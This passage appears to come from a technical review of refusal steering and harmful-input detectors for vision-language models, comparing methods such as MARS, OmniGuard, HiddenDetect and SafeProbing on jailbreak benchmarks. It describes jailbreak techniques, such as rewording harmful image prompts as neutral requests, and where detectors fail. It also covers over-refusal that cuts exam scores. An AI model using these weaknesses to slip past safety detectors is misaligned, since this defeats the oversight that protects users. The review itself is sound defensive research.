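The ablation does not always isolate the effect of the threshold. In Gemma 3, removing the re-centering lowered refusals of unsafe pictures from 43.3% to 26.4%. If raw scores were positive for nearly all pictures, the gate would have opened at least as often, so refusals should not have dropped. The ablation may also have changed the size of the push or the chosen layer, because both depend on the colored-image average.

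The estimate of the average is stable even with far fewer images. With 8 colored images instead of 128, refusals of unsafe pictures fell from 68.1% to 63.7% in Molmo2 and changed by less than a percentage point in the other models. All of the images were plain colors, so this doesn't show that photographs of neutral scenes would give the same average.

Removing the gate made almost no difference to refusals but lowered scores on MMMU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions with images, by 0.5 to 2.2 points. Without the gate, MARS pushes safe inputs away from refusal, which is unnecessary and can make a good answer worse.

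MARS also worked on LLaVA-1.5-13B, where it raised refusals on unsafe ViSU pictures by 28.1 points, even though the model had refused only 33 of the 100 harmful instructions used to compute its direction. A text direction can therefore help in an older model with weak refusals, provided the method accounts for the offset.

A trained classifier doesn't necessarily do better. Self-Aware Safety Augmentation, which was trained on harmful and harmless images, made Gemma 3 refuse 90.0% of unsafe images but also 71.1% of safe ones. It made Qwen3-VL refuse only 20.1% of unsafe images, compared with 78.5% for MARS.

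### Jailbreaks and video

D'Incà and colleagues also tested HADES, whose images combine harmful scenes with written cues. The models refused most of its explicitly harmful prompts, but they refused far less often when the researchers replaced each prompt with a neutral request for details on how to perform the activity in the image. Another benchmark, Video-SafetyBench, pairs harmful videos with harmless-looking questions, such as how to hide the marks on a child's arm. The table gives refusal rates in percent.

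| Model | HADES, explicit prompt | HADES, neutral prompt | HADES, neutral prompt with MARS | Video | Video with MARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 85.7 | 17.9 | 59.2 | – | – |
| Molmo2 8B | 89.4 | 17.2 | 95.8 | 28.8 | 69.2 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 76.6 | 16.7 | 88.3 | 4.7 | 11.9 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 94.7 | 62.0 | 98.3 | 28.8 | 88.2 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 96.5 | 65.3 | 99.5 | 26.2 | 78.2 |

(Other tables in the paper give Molmo2's results with MARS as 92.0% on HADES and 67.8% on video.)

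The video results are impressive because neither the direction nor the colored images came from video. The exception is InternVL3.5, which continued to answer 88% of the video questions, although MARS worked well on it with still images.

Neither test paired harmless pictures or videos with the same kinds of questions. A request for detailed steps might score above the colored images regardless of what the picture shows, so the refusal rates could overstate how well MARS detects harm. The ViSU results are better evidence, unless the safe and unsafe images also differ in some other way, such as style.

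Another problem is that the paper counts any reply containing a phrase such as "I cannot" or "As an AI" as a refusal. With MARS, InternVL3.5 refused 88.3% of the HADES requests by this measure, but a safety classifier judged only 79.8% of its replies safe. At least 8.5% of the replies therefore contained a refusal phrase but were judged unsafe.

A refusal phrase may also have nothing to do with harm. In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) separate refusals for safety reasons from those due to missing visual evidence and those that give no clear reason. They also record replies that contain refusal language but attempt an answer. Applying these categories to the ViSU captions would show how many of the new refusals were responses to unsafe content.

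### The cost for Qwen3.5

On MMMU and MMMU-Pro, MARS changed four models' scores by at most 0.1 points. Qwen3.5's score fell by a quarter on MMMU, from 50.8% to 38.2%, and by almost a third on MMMU-Pro, from 35.6% to 24.5%. The paper describes this as modest over-refusal, which understates the drops.

Qwen3.5 refused only 0.6% of safe pictures when asked for a caption, so the method must affect exam questions differently. Re-centering didn't help, as the model scored 25.8% on MMMU-Pro without it. This is probably because the last-token activation depends on the question as well as the picture, so a threshold that suits captions may be wrong for a physics problem with a diagram. The paper doesn't specify what text accompanied the colored images. Computing a separate neutral average for exam questions would test this explanation.

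### A text-derived intervention that cut replies short

Interventions learned from text can have side effects on images that a harmfulness rate doesn't reveal. Wang, MaungMaung and Echizen (2025), in *SGM*, tested this in LLaVA-1.5-7B with an earlier text method called AurA. It looks for neurons whose activation distinguishes toxic from non-toxic inputs, measures each neuron's AUROC, and multiplies the activations of those that score above chance by

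$$\lambda = 2\,(1-\mathrm{AUROC}).$$

A neuron with an AUROC of 0.5 (chance) keeps its full activation, while one with an AUROC of 0.9 keeps a fifth of it. The researchers used 313 requests from MM-SafetyBench to compare factors learned from text alone with factors learned from images and text together.

| Data used to find the neurons | Harmful replies | Median length in tokens | Replies under 50 tokens | MM-Vet score retained |
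|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 6% | 23 | 161 of 313 | 78.7% |
| Images and text | 6% | 88 | 3 of 313 | 92.9% |

Both versions made the model equally safe by the main measure, but the text version cut many replies short and reduced the model's ordinary performance by about a fifth. It also made the model about 160 times as likely to end a reply immediately. That probability was still below 0.1%, so most of the short replies must have ended after a few words.

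The comparison doesn't prove that the change of modality was responsible. The image-and-text version was trained partly on other MM-SafetyBench pictures, so its training data also matched the test more closely in subject and style. Text examples on the same subjects would have made a fairer comparison.

AurA may have the same problem as an uncentered projection, because it shrinks activations toward zero. If images raise a neuron's activation by a constant offset, multiplying the activation by $\lambda$ removes part of that offset along with any sign of toxicity. One could instead shrink only the difference from the neuron's average for neutral images, $h' = \mu_{\text{neutral}}+\lambda\,(h-\mu_{\text{neutral}})$. If this returned replies to their usual length, the offset would be a likely cause of the short replies.

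### What subtracting one vector cannot fix

Re-centering can correct a misplaced threshold, but it can't help if the refusal direction ranks harmful and safe inputs poorly. D'Incà and colleagues acknowledge that a linear correction is an approximation and that some over-refusal remains. For example, InternVL3.5 refused 10.3% of safe pictures.

The modalities also differ in more than their averages. Sharma and Saxena subtracted the full average of each modality from CLIP-type embeddings, and the image and text distributions still differed in 21 of 23 tests. The remaining variation had several dimensions in every test and still affected the models' decisions. The same could be true of language-model activations, although they are different from CLIP embeddings.

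Text directions can steer a model well even when they differ greatly from image directions. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) compared directions for emotions computed from text and from pictures of faces. In Qwen3-VL, the text and image directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.24, yet adding the text directions at the image tokens changed the model's output almost as much as adding the image directions. A text direction for refusal could also steer well while missing much of what distinguishes unsafe pictures from safe ones.

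A single direction may not cover every kind of refusal, even in text. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computes a separate direction for each category of request that a model should decline. The MARS direction comes from at most 100 harmful instructions, and pictures in categories those instructions don't cover may score poorly along it.

The effect of an image can also vary with the wording of the request. *The Uncontrolled Variable* encoded harmful requests in four ways and gave them to Qwen3-VL-8B with and without a blank canvas. The canvas lowered the success rate by 10 and 12 points for two encodings and raised it by 10 points for another, though the increase narrowly missed statistical significance. If the increase is real, no single correction for the presence of an image would work for all of these requests, even within one model.

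The more effective intervention also depends on the model. In the audit by Yin and colleagues, telling Qwen2.5-VL-7B to ignore the image raised its refusal rate to 71%, more than subtracting the average image shift did at any of the three layers tested. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the same instruction had almost no effect, while subtracting the shift at a late layer raised the refusal rate from 19% to 52%.

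## Detectors designed to work on both text and images

A detector only has to flag harmful inputs, and its designers can train it on images if text alone isn't enough. Five detectors published in 2025 and 2026 work around the gap between text and image activations in different ways. OmniGuard uses a layer where images and their captions have similar activations. HiddenDetect translates activations into words, Learning to Detect and SALLIE train on inputs with images, and SafeProbing runs after the model has started to answer. None of them applies a text probe unchanged to images, so their results are better evidence that models contain usable signs of harm than that a text direction also works on images.

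### A layer where pictures resemble their captions

Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *OMNIGUARD*, first looked for the layer where inputs with the same meaning are most alike, whatever their language or modality. Their U-Score is the average cosine similarity of matching pairs minus that of mismatched pairs:

$$U = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\cos(e_i, l_i)\;-\;\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\cos(e_i, l_j).$$

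For images, $e_i$ is the activation for a caption and $l_i$ is the activation for its picture, each averaged over all input tokens. In Molmo-7B, which has 28 layers, the score peaked at layer 22.

The layer with the highest U-Score could still have a large offset between modalities, as long as the other layers match content even less well. In the invented example with dogs and cats, where every photograph is 10 units from its word, the U-Score is about 0.10. Without the offset it would be 1. The pictures came from MM-Vet v2, a set of ordinary questions about images, so the score doesn't measure whether harmful content is represented similarly in both modalities.

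Verma and colleagues then trained a small neural network on the activations from layer 22. The harmful training examples were 2,000 image-and-text pairs from JailBreakV-28K and 1,024 from VLSafe, where the harm is in the text. The harmless examples were the 517 pairs from MM-Vet v2 that they had used to choose the layer. The table compares the share of harmful inputs flagged by this network and by VLMGuard, an earlier detector that they trained on the same data.

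| Test set | Where the harm is | OmniGuard | VLMGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| HADES | Text beside a picture | 100% | 98.0% |
| SafeBench | Text beside a picture | 91.6% | 73.9% |
| MM-SafetyBench | Picture and question combined | 99.8% | 92.2% |
| RTVLM | Picture and question combined | 89.0% | 94.0% |
| VLSBench | Picture and question combined | 92.2% | 74.5% |
| FigStep | Text printed in the image | 100% | 99.8% |

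These figures are high, but every image test set contained only harmful inputs. A classifier that called everything harmful would score 100% on all of them, and would also be right on 85% of the training examples. OmniGuard doesn't call everything harmful, since it caught only 0.4% of a set of images with encoded text. But the paper gives no false-positive rate for images, so we can't tell how many harmless ones it would flag.

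The researchers tested transfer between languages but ran no such test for images. They trained a text version on about half of 73 natural and artificial languages, and it averaged 81.9% accuracy on the languages it had not seen, compared with 84.9% on all 73. The evidence that the U-Score picks a good layer also comes from text, where the chosen layer reached 73.4% on four toxicity datasets and three other layers reached 59% to 68%.

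### Reading the last token through refusal words

HiddenDetect, by Jiang and colleagues, avoids training a classifier. At each layer it applies the unembedding matrix $W_U$ to the last-token activation and compares the resulting word scores with a vector $r$ that is 1 for each of 20 listed words or word pieces and 0 for everything else:

$$F_l = \cos\big(W_U h_l,\; r\big).$$

In effect, $F_l$ is the average score of the listed words, scaled by the overall size of all the word scores. The list includes "sorry" and "unfortunately" but also "illegal", "criminal" and "deadly", so it mixes signs of refusal with signs of danger. The final detection score is the area under $F_l$ across a range of layers (16 to 29 in LLaVA-1.6-7B).

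Jiang and colleagues chose that range of layers using six harmful and six harmless prompts, four of each with an image. Three of the four harmful prompts with images use the standard wording of MM-SafetyBench or FigStep, the two benchmarks in the image tests. This overlap matters because the choice of layers had a large effect. With simple addition instead of the area, AUROC on FigStep images was 0.83 for the chosen layers and 0.64 for all layers.

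The main results, in AUROC, were as follows.

| Model | XSTest, text | FigStep requests as text | FigStep requests as images | MM-SafetyBench, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 0.868 | 0.976 | 0.846 | 0.997 |
| CogVLM | 0.834 | 0.962 | 0.823 | 0.991 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 0.762 | 0.866 | 0.764 | 0.910 |

In all three models, HiddenDetect scored 0.10 to 0.14 lower on FigStep requests presented as images than on those presented as text. The change of modality could have reduced the separation between harmful and harmless inputs, but the harmless inputs changed too. For text, Jiang and colleagues wrote 300 harmless questions, half of them in FigStep's step-by-step format. For images, they used MM-Vet, whose questions look nothing like FigStep's.

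Oddly, all three models did better on MM-SafetyBench images than on XSTest, which is plain text. This is probably because XSTest includes harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, while the harmless image examples come from MM-Vet, whose questions about fruit or equations don't resemble requests for steps to commit a crime. An AUROC of 0.997 on images is therefore weak evidence that the signal carries over from text to images.

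Jiang and colleagues used the same measure to detect the delayed refusal signals they reported. Indirect wording weakened and delayed the signal even without a picture, and adding a generated picture delayed it further. The researchers attribute the extra delay to combining the picture with the text. This would explain why a picture made little difference to direct requests, whose words were enough to reveal the harm.

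They also report that attacks succeeded more often when the signal peaked later, and conclude that images weaken early safety detection. But indirect wording could cause both the late peak and the attack's success.

*Reading Scene States* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) later applied the same readout to images of 75 scenes, paired with questions that did not state a harmful aim but whose helpful answers would advance one. In Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B, the signal in the last third of the layers was significantly weaker for these inputs than for pictures that illustrated an openly harmful request. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, the difference was not significant. All the inputs were harmful, so the study doesn't show whether the signal would distinguish these scenes from ordinary ones.

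### Learning the pattern of safe inputs

Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, wanted a detector that would catch attacks it had never seen. They trained a linear classifier on the last-token activation at each layer, using 100 harmful requests from AdvBench and 100 harmless questions from GQA, a collection of questions about pictures. A generated picture accompanied every input and matched its text, so the harm was always in the words. The classifiers turn an input into a list of probabilities, one for each layer with an accuracy of at least 90%:

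$$S = \big[\,C_l(h_l)\,\big]_{l \in \text{selected layers}}.$$

A second network, an autoencoder, learns, from harmless inputs only, to compress and rebuild these lists. At test time, the detector's score is the squared error of the rebuilt list, $\lVert \hat S - S\rVert^2$. An unusual pattern of probabilities gives a large error, which the detector treats as a sign of an attack.

The classifiers passed 90% accuracy by the fourth layer, much earlier than is typical in text models. Liang and colleagues suggest that the picture helps the model recognize harm sooner. A simpler explanation is that AdvBench requests and GQA questions differ so much in form that the classifiers can separate them at an early layer by wording alone.

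Even so, the classifiers learned something that carried over to attacks. On average, attacked inputs scored between harmless and openly harmful ones at each layer, which is consistent with an attack removing only part of the separation between them. When the researchers gave the autoencoder raw activations instead of the classifiers' probabilities, the average AUROC fell to between 0.15 and 0.48, which is worse than chance.

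The full method had an average AUROC of 0.9999 over five types of jailbreak in LLaVA-1.6-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and CogVLM when the harmless inputs came from SEED-Bench, a general benchmark for vision-language models. With harmless inputs from MM-Vet v2, the averages were 0.980, 0.982 and 0.968. These results are still very good, but the average reconstruction error for harmless inputs in LLaVA was 11 times as high on MM-Vet v2 as on SEED-Bench.

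That difference makes it hard to set a fixed threshold. Liang and colleagues set theirs at the 90th percentile of the scores for a third harmless set, MOAT, which gave 0.075 for LLaVA. In a fuller version of the study, *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), they used the same percentile of the scores for held-out MM-Vet v2 inputs, and the threshold rose to 0.253 for LLaVA and about fivefold for each of the other two models. All of these inputs were harmless questions with pictures, so changing the kind of question can change a detector's scores substantially even when the modality stays the same.

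### Thresholds in a detector trained on both

Azov, Rivlin and Shtar (2026) trained their detector, SALLIE, on about 45,000 harmless and 20,000 malicious inputs, some with images and some without. The malicious inputs were jailbreaks and prompt injections, which try to override an application's instructions. At each layer in a chosen range, SALLIE finds the $k$ stored training activations most similar to the input's last-token activation. The layer's score is the share of those $k$ that came from malicious inputs, and SALLIE averages the scores across layers.

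They then tested how much of this setup has to change between models. First, they found settings for text and separate settings for images that worked acceptably across two models. Then they adjusted only the threshold for each model, and finally they adjusted everything. The table shows F1 scores on images.

| Model | Shared settings | New threshold only | All settings adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
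| Phi-3.5-Vision | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 0.68 | 0.98 | – |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| SmolVLM2-2.2B | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.44 |

In Phi-3.5 and Gemma-4, the detector ranked malicious images above harmless ones almost perfectly, and only its threshold was wrong. This resembles the offset problem, but it isn't evidence about the modality gap itself, because the researchers had set the shared threshold on images rather than text, to suit both Gemma-3 and Phi-3.5.

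For Gemma-3, by contrast, a new threshold made no difference, but choosing new layers and other settings helped. The best layers were 17 to 33 for images and 0 to 16 for text. A detector that used the text layers for images would have missed information available in the later layers.

Even a threshold set on images can fail on new images. Azov and colleagues chose thresholds that gave at most 0.1% false positives on their validation data. On the test images, the fully adjusted version of the detector for Phi-3.5 flagged 11% of harmless inputs.

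The malicious images were mostly pictures of text, including FigStep and prompt injections that the researchers converted to images. SALLIE may therefore have learned partly to recognize images full of instructions, and its results on these images don't show that it would detect a harmful photograph. The totals also don't show how widely detection varied between benchmarks. The fully adjusted Gemma-3 version caught 99% of the injections in one benchmark and none of the 140 in another.

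### Reading the model while it answers

A detector that reads the model's answer doesn't need image and text activations to match, because any harm in the answer appears as ordinary text.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing*, built such a detector, called SafeProbing, mainly for text models. It pauses at randomly chosen points in the reply, temporarily adds the words "Note that this is", and measures how likely the model is to continue with "illegal and unethical". If $d_1,\dots,d_n$ are the tokens of that continuation, the score is

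$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P\big(d_i \mid \text{prompt, reply so far, added words, } d_{<i}\big).$$

A low value means the model assigns the warning a high probability. If $L$ falls below 2.0 at any check, the system stops the reply and returns a refusal. SafeProbing uses output probabilities rather than activations, so strictly speaking it isn't a harmfulness probe.

The timing of the checks strongly affects the results. In one text example about identity theft, $L$ was 4.37 after the introduction, 0.16 after the first harmful instruction and 5.29 after a closing paragraph about protecting people. On one set of text jailbreaks for Qwen2.5-7B, checking only the finished reply gave 28.8% safe outcomes, while checking at 5% of the steps gave 93.1% but made replies about 12% slower.

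Zhao and colleagues also measured $L$ in three vision-language models without any extra training. The table gives the average, with the 10th and 90th percentiles in brackets.

| Replies | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | GLM-4V-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-SafetyBench | 1.72 (1.18–2.51) | 0.71 (0.12–1.96) | 0.81 (0.17–1.75) |
| FigStep | 1.48 (1.17–1.96) | 1.70 (0.26–3.75) | 1.67 (0.32–4.30) |
| HADES | 1.74 (1.08–2.53) | 1.12 (0.17–2.65) | 1.52 (0.22–2.98) |
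| Harmless | 3.70 (3.30–4.28) | 4.74 (3.91–5.61) | 5.93 (4.91–7.00) |

The paper gives no AUROC or detection rate for these models, but the percentiles allow a rough estimate of AUROC. In every column, the 90th percentile for each attack is below the 10th percentile for harmless replies. At least 90% of harmful replies therefore scored lower than at least 90% of harmless ones, so AUROC is at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and probably much higher.

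The text threshold of 2.0 is too strict in several cases. It would miss more than 10% of the HADES replies in all three models, although a threshold of 3.0 would catch at least 90% of them with fewer than 10% false alarms. This looks like an offset, but the change of model could have caused it rather than the images, since the threshold came from a text-only version of Qwen.

Zhao and colleagues interpret low values of $L$ as a sign that the model was aware of the harm all along but kept writing to stay fluent. As with the warnings that Wei and colleagues counted, though, the model may have recognized the harm only after writing it. This uncertainty hardly matters for blocking harmful replies, but it means SafeProbing can't show whether models recognize harm in pictures before they answer.

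### How test data can flatter a detector

The table summarizes what each detector learned from, what it reads and what kind of images it faced.

| Detector | Data used to fit or tune it | What it reads | Harm in the image tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniGuard | Pictures with harmful or harmless questions | Average over all tokens; layer 22 of 28 in Molmo-7B | In the text, in the picture with a question, or printed |
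| HiddenDetect | 12 prompts, eight with images | Last token; layers 16–29 in LLaVA-1.6-7B | In pictures or printed |
| Learning to Detect | Harmful text with matching pictures; harmless questions with pictures | Last token; all layers with accurate classifiers | Several types of jailbreak |
| SALLIE | Text and images together | Last token; range depends on model and modality | Mostly printed |
| SafeProbing | Threshold from text replies | Word probabilities during the reply | In pictures, in text or printed |

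Changing only the harmless inputs can change how well a detector appears to work. Liang and colleagues tested several detectors on the same attacks with two different harmless sets. Besides HiddenDetect, they included GradSafe, which uses the model's gradients, and JailGuard, which compares the replies the model gives to altered copies of an input. These are the average AUROCs for LLaVA-1.6-7B.

| Detector | Harmless inputs from SEED-Bench | Harmless inputs from MM-Vet v2 |
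|---|---|---|
| Learning to Detect | 1.000 | 0.980 |
| HiddenDetect | 0.867 | 0.807 |
| GradSafe | 0.730 | 0.608 |
| JailGuard | 0.729 | 0.481 |

JailGuard went from moderately useful to slightly worse than chance. But MM-Vet v2 isn't always the harder set. HiddenDetect's average in Qwen2.5-VL-7B rose from 0.676 with SEED-Bench to 0.816 with MM-Vet v2. Neither set contains harmless inputs chosen to resemble the attacks, so even the lower figures could be too optimistic.

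A detector with a high AUROC can also miss every attack when its threshold is set to allow few false positives. On images with disguised text in CogVLM, Liang and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.913 for HiddenDetect, with SEED-Bench as the harmless set. At a threshold that allowed 1% false positives, it detected none of the attacks. Nearly all the attack images must have scored above most harmless images but below the few highest-scoring ones. Using a stricter threshold, Azov and colleagues found that HiddenDetect missed every FigStep image in their test, although Jiang and colleagues had reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.85 on FigStep.

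F1 can mislead in the opposite direction when a test contains many attacks. Azov and colleagues also tested detectors that read only the text accompanying each image. One of these, EEG-Defender, had an F1 of 0.81 on visual attacks, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which processed the images, scored 0.54. EEG-Defender caught all the FigStep attacks, probably because of their standard wording, but it also flagged 53% of harmless inputs. Another text-only detector, PIShield, flagged every harmless input and still had an F1 of 0.63.

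None of the five detectors' main image tests pairs each harmful picture with a similar harmless one under the same question, so their scores could reflect the wording or the type of image. The tests also don't include a probe fitted only on text and applied to images with its threshold unchanged, which would measure the transfer failure that these detectors aim to avoid. D'Incà and colleagues did use paired safe and unsafe pictures, but they measured refusals after steering instead of a detector's scores. Their re-centering also takes much less work, since it needs only a few plain colored images.
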